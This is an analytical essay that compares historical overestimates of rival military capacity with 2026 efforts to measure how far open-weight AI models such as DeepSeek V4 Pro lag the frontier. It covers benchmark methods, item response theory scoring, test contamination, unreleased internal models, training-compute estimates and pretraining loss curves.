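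This is a good reason to prepare for what a rival could do. But capacity is only an upper limit, and a forecast also has to allow for the chance that the rival won't use all of it. In 1961 the Soviet Union could probably have built many more missiles than it did. In 1909 the Admiralty overestimated even the upper limit, because it had seen the German workshops and didn't know about the delays.

Worst-case planning adds a separate error when readers mistake the worst case for a forecast. Admiral Fisher, the head of the British navy, wrote that "we must have a large margin against lying". Such a margin is sensible if everyone can see how large it is. In June 1961 the State Department's intelligence chief wanted the agencies to publish two figures, the probable Soviet force and the largest that the evidence allowed. He put the first at 75 to 125 launchers and the second at 200, and stressed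 that 200 was definitely less likely than 100. Both figures were far too high, but he clearly separated his worst case from his forecast.

When analysts add safety margins to their estimates without disclosing them, the margins can multiply. Suppose one analyst raises the estimate of factory output by half to be safe, another does the same for the share of missiles that are ready to fire, and a third for the number of undiscovered sites. If the final estimate is the product of these three quantities, it will be more than three times what it would have been without the margins.

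It is harder to judge how much self-interest contributed. *The Economist* blamed the 1909 scare on the arms trade and noted that British naval spending had since risen by £12 million and German spending by £3 million. H. H. Mulliner, who managed an arms company, had been warning the Admiralty about Krupp's expansion since 1906, but Seligmann shows that the Admiralty distrusted him. One officer asked for confirmation from "an unprejudiced source", and the navy's own attaché supplied it. McKenna had arrived at the Admiralty as an opponent of higher naval spending, and he risked his career by changing his mind. The Admiralty was less careful with Dawson, whose company also sold warships and guns.

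The American services' estimates of Soviet forces roughly followed their budget interests. The Air Force, which operated the bombers and most of the long-range missiles, usually gave the highest figures, and the Army and Navy gave the lowest. But even the Army and Navy expected 50 Soviet missiles in mid-1961, more than twelve times the true number, and the CIA, which didn't buy missiles, expected 150. Self-interest might explain why the Air Force overestimated by more than the others, but not why all of them overestimated.

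Most of the agencies thought the Soviet Union wanted a force large enough to deter an attack, or to strike first if war seemed certain. Air Force analysts thought the Soviet Union wanted "decisive military superiority", and so expected it to build as much as it could. They may have sincerely believed this and also benefited from it.

Finally, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev lied, boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. At the end of 1960 he told allied leaders privately that 300 would be enough to destroy the United States. The June 1961 estimate includes a report from secret sources that Soviet officers called claims of hundreds of missiles "idle talk", but the agencies put it in a footnote and kept their range of 50 to 100.

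Tirpitz tried to reassure the British by telling them that Germany would have 13 dreadnoughts in 1912. His statement was broadly true, and the figure turned out to be too high, but British officials thought he was hiding something worse. Half a century later, many Americans believed an alarming Soviet claim that was false. Analysts who are already worried about a rival may therefore learn little from what its leaders say.

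### Belfield's case against racing, and the reply

Belfield argues that scientists and analysts sped up two races that their rivals weren't running. Without the Manhattan Project, he suggests, nuclear weapons might have arrived a decade later, perhaps after Stalin's death in 1953, when countries might have had a better chance of agreeing to control them. He thinks the missile gap brought ICBM deployment forward by about five years. Both figures are guesses, and the first depends on how quickly the United States, Britain or the Soviet Union would have built a bomb in peacetime.

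Ellsberg's memories of RAND help explain the mistake. The analysts were clever, worked seventy-hour weeks and believed they were saving the world. Ellsberg and a colleague didn't join the pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect it. The analysts also trusted the secret estimates they had access to more than public information, and Ellsberg later wrote that his clearances "had been my undoing."

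Belfield sees a similar mood among people who work on AI risk, and worries that they will one day support an all-out American project because they believe China has one. He wants them to find out whether a rival really has such a project, for example by checking whether its best researchers have stopped publishing or where it is using large amounts of compute.

One reader replied that this argument relies on hindsight. In 1941 nobody in Washington could rule out a German bomb, and a Nazi monopoly on the bomb could have decided the war. In late 1957 the Soviet Union was ahead in testing long-range missiles. It can be right to prepare for a threat that will probably never appear if ignoring a real one could be fatal and preparing unnecessarily would only waste money. Learning later that there was no threat doesn't make the precaution foolish.

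Belfield largely accepts this, and had already written that the scientists were "arguably right" to join the Manhattan Project given what they knew. But insurance doesn't usually make fires more likely, while building a new weapon can create new dangers, including a race that wasn't happening before. The reply is therefore stronger for the German bomb, where losing the race could have meant defeat, than for the bomber gap, where the United States already had a large nuclear force.

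It also can't justify continuing after the facts are known. The Manhattan Project went on after Alsos reported, and the United States didn't slow its missile programme after September 1961. This is the stronger part of Belfield's case because it doesn't depend on officials having known more than they did. By then they could no longer say that the rival was about to win, though they may have had other reasons to continue.

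Correcting the estimate also carried some risk. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, a senior Pentagon official, said in a speech that the United States was far ahead. Belfield thinks Soviet leaders took this as a deliberate humiliation, and that it may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later. The largest nuclear test in history took place nine days after the speech. Belfield describes the test as a response to the speech, but Khrushchev had announced it several days before Gilpatric spoke.

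### Why the Soviet bomb came as a surprise

A tendency to exaggerate threats does not explain why officials expected the Soviet atomic bomb too late. One explanation is that they reasoned from Soviet capacity in both periods but judged it differently. In the 1940s they underestimated both Soviet resources and Stalin's determination. By 1960 they thought the Soviet Union had plenty of factories, and they overestimated how much Khrushchev wanted to spend on his first ICBM.

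CIA analysts also treated missing evidence in opposite ways in 1949 and 1960. In July 1949 they had seen no sign of suitable Soviet graphite, so they forecast a later bomb. In 1960 they had seen no ICBM sites outside the test range, but they assumed that many were hidden. The surprises of 1949 and 1957 may have taught them the reasonable lesson not to rely on a lack of evidence, but they seem to have overcorrected.

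Officials also had to predict different things, since the Soviet bomb forecast concerned the date of a single explosion, while forecasts of warships, bombers and missiles concerned the size of a whole force. A government can concentrate its best people and scarcest materials on one working example and still take years to build a hundred more. The Soviet Union was first to test an ICBM but had only four ready in 1961. Its first atomic test also came years before it produced bombs in quantity.

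This suggests that officials may expect a rival's first success later than it comes and its large-scale production sooner. The German bomb doesn't fit this pattern, because the scientists feared a first success that never came. If the pattern applies to AI, a follower might match a leading model's test scores sooner than expected but take longer than expected to get enough chips to run such models for millions of users.

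A few famous cases can't establish how often a rival is overestimated or underestimated. People remember an estimate when it leads to a panic or a shock. The bomber and missile gaps also aren't really independent cases, since the same agencies made both mistakes within a few years. A reader made a similar objection to Belfield, who had discussed two overestimates at length but only briefly mentioned the forecast that put the Soviet bomb too late. Belfield agreed that his examples couldn't show which error was more common, and said he had meant them as a warning.

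Less famous estimates from the same years were better. In June 1961, the agencies were badly wrong about ICBMs, but their estimate for the shorter-range missiles aimed mainly at Europe was about right. The September revision left that estimate essentially unchanged, at 250 to 300 launchers. The Soviet Union was building these shorter-range missiles quickly, but not the ones that could reach America.

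Later forecasts may have underestimated the Soviet Union. In March 1963, US intelligence agencies saw no sign that it was trying to match the United States in number of intercontinental weapons (National Intelligence Estimate, 1963). Around 1970 it overtook the United States in ICBM launchers. The agencies could still have been right in 1963, since Soviet leaders may have changed their plans afterwards. To learn whether overestimates or underestimates are more common, a historian would have to collect all the dated estimates an agency made over several decades, including those that caused no trouble, and compare each with what the rival had at the time.

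## How test results put the same model two months or eight months behind

Published estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the frontier in spring 2026 ranged from two months to eight. Analysts disagreed this much even though they could test the released model, whereas American analysts in 1961 had to guess how many Soviet missiles they had failed to photograph. Some of the disagreement about DeepSeek comes from how analysts convert scores into months, but most comes from their choice of tests.

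### From a score to a number of months

Analysts calculate a lag by counting the days between a leading model first reaching a score and the follower reaching it. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights and 93 days behind on 3 December. The first figure is how long the follower took to catch up. Someone choosing a model to download would care more about the second, which is how long ago a leading model first reached the level of the best freely available one.

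Lags at release vary a lot between models. By Raschka's method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and DeepSeek's R1 was 130. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December 2026, was 175 days behind.

The frontier also rises in jumps, so the measured lag depends on which earlier model an analyst counts from. Suppose the best closed model scores 150 in August, a new one scores 153 in November, and an open-weight model scores 151 the following April. Raschka counts from the first closed model that scored at least as high, which gives a lag of five months. Another analyst might count from the older model that the new one most resembles, pick the one from August, and get eight months. CAISI used this second method when it compared V4 Pro with GPT-5, although it also fitted trend lines to American and Chinese models and found the lines roughly eight months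 apart.

Analysts who track lags over time also have to assign each lag a date. Ihle and colleagues (2026), in *How far behind are open models?*, give the example of R1, which matched o1-preview on several tests 4.3 months after o1-preview's release. Analysts can date this lag to January 2025, when R1 caught up (*backward-looking*), or to September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and nobody could yet have known how long the lag would be (*forward-looking*).

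Nobody yet knows the forward-looking lag for the newest leading models, because followers haven't matched them. Leaving these models out of an average makes the lag look too short. If followers have matched three of the last ten leading models, those three were probably the easiest to match, and the other seven leads are still growing. Ihle and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring only backward.

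### One model with many lags

V4 Pro came out on 24 April 2026. At least three groups besides CAISI and DeepSeek compared it with older models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* interpreted DeepSeek's report. A web page called *How far behind is open-source AI?* used the Artificial Analysis index. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking.

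| Basis of the estimate | Models that V4 Pro roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's scores, as CAISI read them | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| *DeepSeek-V4*, on reasoning | Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | 3 to 6 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek's report, as the Council on Foreign Relations read it | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Opus 4.5 | About 6 months |
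| AISI, a long simulated cyberattack | None (it did worse than Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |
| CAISI's own tests | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

Three of these estimates come from the same report by DeepSeek. CAISI read the scores as showing V4 Pro level with two American models that were 50 and 78 days old. DeepSeek's researchers were more modest, writing that V4 Pro did better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning tests but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Based on those models' release dates, it lagged in reasoning by about two to four and a half months, so "3 to 6" months was, if anything, pessimistic. The Council on Foreign Relations compared it with models from "roughly half a year ago", but the oldest of them was a little over five months old.

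An index from an outside company produced almost the same two-month figure, so that figure doesn't depend entirely on DeepSeek's choice of tests. AISI, like CAISI, found a long lag. Its simulated attack has 32 steps across a corporate network of about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. V4 Pro got less far than Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that was not the best at hacking when it came out. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than its 70 short tasks because it has only a few such simulations.

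### How CAISI turns answers into a score

CAISI gives every model an ability θ and every question a difficulty δ. It then assumes that the chance p of a correct answer is:

**p = σ(θ − δ)**

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering it correctly. CAISI ran 35 models on 16 sets of questions and estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who took different exams.

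The odds of success are p/(1 − p), which equals e^(θ − δ). If we divide one model's odds on a question by another's, δ cancels, so the ratio depends only on the difference in ability. On CAISI's scale, every 200 points triple the odds. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so the gap is 460 points, or 2.3 steps of 200. Since 3^2.3 is about 12, GPT-5.5 has roughly 12 times V4 Pro's odds of solving any given task.

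That number is approximate. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), 400 points multiply the odds by ten, which would make the ratio about 14. Each score also has a margin of error of 28 points, so if the errors are independent, the ratio could plausibly be from 10 to 16.

Twelve times the odds doesn't mean twelve times as many correct answers. The effect on the percentage depends on how hard the question is:

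| V4 Pro's chance of success | GPT-5.5's chance of success | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58% | 48 points |
| 50% | 93% | 43 points |
| 90% | 99% | 9 points |

This is why percentage gaps on leaderboards can mislead. The difference in ability is the same in every row, but a leaderboard made of easy questions would make the two models look similar. In CAISI's results, for example, GPT-5.5 scored 99 percent and V4 Pro 96 on problems from the Stanford Math Tournament. On FrontierScience, a test based on science olympiads, they scored 79 and 74. The gap in points is smaller in mathematics, but GPT-5.5's odds of answering correctly were about four times V4 Pro's in mathematics and only 1.3 times V4 Pro's in science. The mathematics result is also very noisy, because the test has 58 problems and three percentage points amount to about two of them.

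Mixing easy and hard questions also hides part of the gap. If half the questions on a test were like the first row of the table and half like the last, V4 Pro would score 50 percent and GPT-5.5 would score 79. The odds ratio calculated from those totals would be less than 4 instead of 12. CAISI found similar scores on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, with 46 percent for V4 Pro and 79 for GPT-5.5.

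The eight-month lag depends on how fast the leader improved in the past, so it predicts when the follower will reach the leader's current level only if the follower improves just as fast. GPT-5.5 came out one day before V4 Pro and about eight and a half months after GPT-5, the model that V4 Pro resembled. American models gained some 460 points on the scale in that time. Chinese models would need another eight and a half months to reach GPT-5.5's level if they gained points at the same rate, and seventeen months if they gained them at half that rate.

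The formula assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. If a model is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking, its score falls in between and describes neither skill well. The number can also be hard to estimate. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated test results under 18,000 sets of conditions and found that some of the estimation methods that can handle large tests produce unreliable rankings when there are few models, or when the models' abilities don't follow a bell curve. CAISI's sample of 35 models is small compared with the thousands of students who might sit an exam. This is a reason to distrust small differences in its scores, but hardly a reason to distrust a difference of 460 points.

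### The tests behind the eight months

How far V4 Pro lagged depends on whether it matched models like Opus 4.6, which was about two and a half months old. It roughly did on DeepSeek's tests. On CAISI's scale, however, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 Pro scored 800, which means Opus 4.6 had three times the odds of success. CAISI's individual test results show where V4 Pro lost those points.

| Test | Task | Questions | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
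|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | Semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | Private | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | Public | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad science | Public | 74% | 72% | 79% |
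| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | Public | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | Public | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | Public | 97% | 92% | 100% |

In science and mathematics, V4 Pro matched or slightly beat Opus 4.6. It fell behind mainly on the first three tests, by 14 to 17 points each, and DeepSeek's report includes none of those three.

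CAISI's total score gives equal weight to five subjects, and then to each test within a subject. ARC-AGI-2 was the only test of abstract reasoning that V4 Pro took, and CTF-Archive-Diamond was the only test of hacking, so each probably made up about a fifth of its score. PortBench, one of two software tests, made up about a tenth. Together, these three tests made up about half of the score, while the three mathematics tests made up a fifth. An analyst who cared mainly about mathematics could give it more weight and find a much shorter lag. The hacking score is also partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the challenges and used its statistical model to fill in the rest.

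DeepSeek and CAISI both published results for two of the tests. On GPQA-Diamond they agreed almost exactly, at 90 percent. On SWE-Bench Verified, DeepSeek reported 80.6 percent for V4 Pro and 80.8 for Opus 4.6, while CAISI found 74 and 79. CAISI says its scores on this test tend to be lower than others', probably because it uses different instructions, supporting software and limits on how much text a model may process. The set-up can affect one model more than another, although here it accounts for only a few points.

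DeepSeek's report includes tests that its model lost. V4 Pro scored 38 percent on a set of hard mathematics problems, against 54 for GPT-5.4 and 61 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek also ran a private test of 30 programming tasks that its engineers had faced at work. V4 Pro solved 67 percent of them and Opus 4.5 solved 70 percent, a difference of one task. Opus 4.5 was already five months old, so V4 Pro did no better than an older model even on DeepSeek's own test.

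V4 Pro did badly on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, whose questions were secret, but also on CTF-Archive, which CAISI describes as a public test. These three tests also differ from the others in what they demand. Hacking a system or rewriting a whole program takes many steps, and one mistake can ruin the result, whereas a mathematics question has a short answer. V4 Pro might have fallen behind because it couldn't practise on the questions, or because it is worse at long or unfamiliar tasks. To separate these explanations, someone could write new questions in the style of GPQA, keep them private and see which models' scores dropped.

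### Public and private tests across many models

Ihle and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 17 sets of tests, nine public and eight private. For each test they set a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between a closed model first reaching each score and an open-weight model doing so. This produced about 110 measurements. In spring 2026, open-weight models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

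These figures aren't directly comparable with Raschka's, because one open-weight model can match several earlier scores at once, each with its own lag. If V4 Pro officially scored about as well on ARC-AGI-2 as it did for CAISI, it would be the first open-weight model to match some scores set by models from November 2025, about five months earlier. It would also be the first to match some lower scores set eight or nine months earlier. Raschka would record only the lag for a model's highest score. Ihle and colleagues also count the lags for the lower scores, so that long lags stay in the record.

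Few testers run every model, so some results were missing. The researchers discarded a measurement if an untested model would probably have reached that score first. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgements, and the researchers overruled it only to restore measurements. The public and private results rose and fell together even though they came from entirely different tests, which is some reason to trust the trend in both.

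Epoch AI estimated the average lag at three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, both closer to the public figure. The first average was 3.5 months before rounding, and the second falls well within its 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The first average also covers nearly three years, while the second covers five months. The rise from three to four months is therefore weak evidence that the lag grew.

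Epoch AI's definition of catching up affects the result more. Scores on its index are uncertain, so it counts an open-weight model as having caught up if the older closed model isn't significantly better. In the first study, DeepSeek-V2 counted as matching GPT-4 with a score of 125 against 126. For 2026, Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and required the open-weight model to score higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If it had required a strictly higher score, the average lag would have been six months rather than four.

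Epoch AI found longer lags for particular skills. The lag was six to seven months in hacking and, in September 2026, about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture during assembly. Lags for single skills don't show that the general lag rose from four months to seven over the summer.

The sources disagree on whether the lag is growing. Ihle and colleagues found that it was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and has since fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months. Much of this disagreement could come from the starting point. V3 and R1 came out less than a month apart, but a trend that starts with V3 goes down, while one that starts with R1 is much more likely to go up. AISI found that the lag in hacking was 6 to 10 months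 for most of 2025 and had narrowed to between 4 and 7 months for V4 Pro and a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.2.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, instead describe a cycle in which a leading company finds a new approach and jumps ahead, and others then work out how to copy it. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own tests. They find that in each era, open-weight models took about half as long to match the first closed model as in the one before. Open-weight models matched o1-preview in 8.5 months and Opus 4.5, which the researchers treat as the start of the current era, in 4.8 months. But GPT-5.2 came out within weeks of Opus 4.5, scored higher on their tests and stayed ahead of open-weight models for six months. If GPT-5.2 is the starting point, the time fell by less than a third. With only three eras, the pattern could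 easily be a coincidence.

Cloutier and colleagues' figure for o1-preview also conflicts with the 4.3 months that Ihle and colleagues give. On Cloutier and colleagues' combined score, the original R1 was 12 points below o1-preview, and only an updated version from May 2025 closed the gap. R1 had matched o1-preview on some tests but not others, so each figure is right for the tests used to calculate it.

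### Errors in both directions

The best-known reason to think measured lags are too short is that developers train towards public tests. In the crudest case, the questions and answers end up in the training data. A developer can also train a model on similar tasks without seeing the real ones. Cloutier and colleagues describe how companies build training exercises that closely imitate a popular test. Keeping the questions private prevents the first problem but only partly prevents the second, because a developer can still guess what sort of question to expect.

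Closed developers can do all of this too, so it distorts the lag only if followers do it more, which Epoch AI thinks is plausible. Ihle and colleagues speculate that large closed companies have more varied data, learn more from paying customers and put less weight on test scores, which would make the lag on everyday work even longer than on private tests. Cloutier and colleagues offer a little evidence for this. Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 on their tests, but they still prefer Fable for their own work, partly because of the products around it. Measured lags are also too short when the leader has a stronger unreleased model.

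Other errors make the lag look too long, and several mainly affect private tests. To keep questions secret, testers often avoid a Chinese developer's own servers and run its open-weight models through other hosting companies that promise not to store any data. Those companies sometimes set up a model incorrectly, which makes it perform slightly worse than it should. Ihle and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain some of the difference between public and private tests. It probably doesn't explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on hardware it had set up itself, used DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond.

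Random error also tends to inflate the leaders' advantage. The first model to reach a score has often scored too high by chance, and testers usually run more closed models than open ones. Suppose each result has a typical random error of 2 points. On average, the luckiest of ten equally good models will score about 3 points too high, and the luckiest of three less than 2. The closed group would reach each score a little early even if its models were no better.

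Some private tests are also less private for the leading developers. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and has access to most of them. The semi-private ARC-AGI puzzles pass through closed developers' servers whenever someone tests their models. If a developer benefited from this access, its model would have reached each score too early, making the lag look longer than it was. Ihle and colleagues count both tests as private, so this may explain part of their 8 to 10 month lag.

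AISI says it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because it didn't try to tune its set-up to them. It also gave every model the same number of tokens rather than the same amount of money. One attempt at its simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro at advertised prices. An attacker with $85 could run V4 Pro about 70 times and would need only one attempt to work. Those extra attempts would shorten V4 Pro's lag at equal cost if it fails at random, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

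Nobody has measured the size of each of these errors, so we can't correct the lag by adding them up. For V4 Pro, the evidence that two months is too short seems stronger than the evidence that eight is too long. DeepSeek's researchers themselves put the lag at three to six months, and their private programming test and AISI's hacking tests all point to at least five. Eight months is a reasonable estimate for long or unfamiliar tasks, but it is too high for mathematics and science.

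### When a competitor's government runs the tests

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, so readers in Beijing and elsewhere may suspect it of choosing tests that make Chinese models look bad. CAISI says it committed to its tests in advance and did not select them based on results. That rules out the most obvious kind of cheating, such as running thirty tests and publishing only the nine on which DeepSeek did worst.

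It doesn't rule out a set of tests that favours American models from the start. CAISI already had some idea of where Chinese models were weak. In December 2025, it reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40 percent on a hacking test called Cybench, where GPT-5 scored 73.5 percent. On the science test GPQA, the scores were 84 and 87 percent. Anyone who then gave hacking a fifth of the total could expect to find a longer lag than with science and mathematics tests alone. CAISI also had a good reason to include hacking, since a government has to worry about what foreign models can do in a cyberattack.

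The tests also changed between evaluations. The results for Kimi K2 Thinking came from eight tests and included no lag in months. In July 2026 CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. By then CAISI had added a second hacking test, and its published results no longer included ARC-AGI-2, one of the tests on which V4 Pro did worst. The drop in the lag from eight months to six may therefore reflect a better Chinese model, a different set of tests or both.

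Some of CAISI's choices suggest that it wasn't trying to make Chinese models look bad. It reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. When it tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a special prompt from the model's developer, without which the scores would have been 5 to 10 percent lower. It also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, a model only four months older, on hacking. Britain's AISI reached the same result on its short tasks. This confirmation isn't fully independent, because Britain is an American ally, but AISI used its own tests.

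Because DeepSeek published V4 Pro's weights, a Chinese institute could repeat most of CAISI's evaluation and check the scores. It couldn't repeat PortBench, because CAISI keeps the questions secret so that developers can't train on them. Outsiders have to trust CAISI's result on that test. CAISI could reduce this problem by publishing some of the questions after each evaluation and replacing them with new ones, but it would then have to show that the new questions were just as hard.

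## What laboratories and governments cannot see of a rival's programme

Testers disagreed about DeepSeek V4 Pro even though they could all run it. A laboratory cannot run a model that a rival has finished but not released. It also has to guess how much compute the rival used, which methods the rival has not disclosed, and how much the rival's AI systems speed up its research. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published some figures that laboratories normally keep secret, and several outside guesses proved to be far off.

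### Models that only their developer can use

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave outsiders a rare look at three models that only Anthropic could use. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) charts them alongside other Claude models from 2023 onwards. A Chinese news article by 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), lists their scores on AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of Epoch AI's index.

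| Model | Date in 2026 | Released? | AECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June | Yes | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August | Yes | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August | No | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | September | Yes | 177.4 |
| Internal model | September | No | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | Autumn | Yes | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November | No | 186.3 |

In September Anthropic had an internal model that scored higher than Fable 5.2, which was still its best released model in early December. Anyone who judged the company by its products early that month was therefore at least two months out of date. By November the best internal model scored 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, a bigger gap than between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

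OpenAI's best released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 176.4 on the same index. Anthropic's best released model scored 3 points higher, and its best internal model almost 10 points higher. Anthropic can't calculate the gap between the two companies' best models, because OpenAI also has a stronger unreleased model whose score Anthropic doesn't know. These leads are also approximate, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the public one.

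The lag between released models is a good guide to the real lag only if both sides hold their models back for the same length of time. If the leader waits two months and the follower releases its models immediately, the follower will look closer than it is, while a follower that waits longer than the leader will look further behind than it is.

Models that a developer keeps internal can also distort the trend outsiders see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably see one jump, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. That reading no longer fits once the internal models are included.

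### How much compute a model took

Laboratories rarely say how much compute they use to train a model, so outsiders estimate it from clues such as prices and chip supply. On 4 December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said these estimates had usually been too high. He disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and in some cases far fewer (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

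We can see how an estimate goes wrong from a discussion that started the next day under backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. Vladimir Nesov, who had published estimates for Claude Opus 4.x, explained there how he was revising them. A common rule of thumb is:

**training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data**

For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, analysts count the active ones. Nesov had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each, which gives 3 × 10^26 operations. He now guesses 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each, which gives about 7 × 10^25. The new figure is less than a quarter of the old one, although neither assumption changed by more than a factor of two. An error in the number of parameters is squared in the estimate, because bigger models also get more data.

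Nesov had inferred the size partly from what Anthropic earns on each answer it sells, which depends on how efficiently its chips run. He had assumed the chips achieve 60 to 70 percent of their potential, but now thinks 40 percent is more likely. His hardware estimate fell only by half, from the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 25,000, because he now also assumes a more precise number format, which the chips process more slowly.

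The new estimate may be wrong too. McCandlish gave only an upper limit and didn't say which models were under it. Nesov changed several assumptions at once to fit one new fact, and other combinations would fit it equally well. He also notes that a claim about "most" models allows for exceptions, and still thinks Fable 5 may have taken 3 × 10^26 operations.

A wrong estimate of a model's training compute changes the explanation for its developer's lead as well as the lead's apparent length. Suppose a competitor can use 3 × 10^25 operations. If Opus 4.x took 3 × 10^26, the competitor has a tenth of the compute it needs, which is a lag of 12 months when effective compute grows tenfold a year. If Opus 4.x took 7 × 10^25, the competitor is short by a factor of about 2.3, a lag of less than five months. Opus 4.x is equally capable in both cases, so if it took less compute, Anthropic must have better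 methods than outsiders thought. The competitor would need to match those methods before it could catch up in five months. Methods tend to spread faster than chips, so the lead would be less secure.

A single training run also uses only part of a laboratory's compute. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run, but that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. Someone who correctly guessed the size of every Claude training run could therefore still badly misjudge Anthropic's total compute. Outsiders know even less about how a company divides that total. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that developers report how they allocate their compute,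 how much of their research AI performs, and how well they oversee their AI agents.

### What a loss curve reveals about private methods

McCandlish also said that Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, but acknowledged that it can't see their training figures. The company may be right, since it can compare its own costs with its rivals' published test results. But the shared-circumstance effect should be strongest for private training methods, which rivals may also have discovered.

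One of the few outside signs of better training methods is *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Developers calculate it after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning trains the model to solve problems and act as an assistant. A sudden drop can come from a bigger model, better data or a better algorithm. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's losses since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he admitted that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Kaplan replied with Anthropic's figures twelve days later.

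Outsiders began to draw conclusions almost at once. Nesov guessed from the loss of Opus 5.5 that Anthropic had found new methods in 2026 equivalent to using about three times as much compute. He can't tell which methods they were, but a rival that believed him would know to look for them.

The losses of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models cannot be meaningfully compared. Anthropic's best internal model has a loss of 0.225 and OpenAI's has a loss of 0.732, but this does not show that Anthropic is ahead, even though lower is better. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that, according to Kaplan, each company uses its own data and its own units, so only the shapes of their loss curves are comparable.

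The choice of text matters because some text is easier to predict. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), OpenAI used a fixed sample of its own code. A company's models might do unusually well on its own code simply because they trained on more code in the same style.

Loss per token can't be compared directly between companies that divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one company divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, its loss per token is 0.9. If the other divides it into 1,500, its loss per token is 0.6, although its model is no better. This affects comparisons between Anthropic and OpenAI, because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, as Davidmanheim observes (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). Developers could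 avoid the problem by testing on the same text and reporting the loss per character, though they would also have to be sure that nobody had trained on that text.

Even a curve that compares one company's own models can mislead. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz mentions a worry that OpenAI's figures may not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how the models split text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the measurement method produced the curve's shape. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of text is small.

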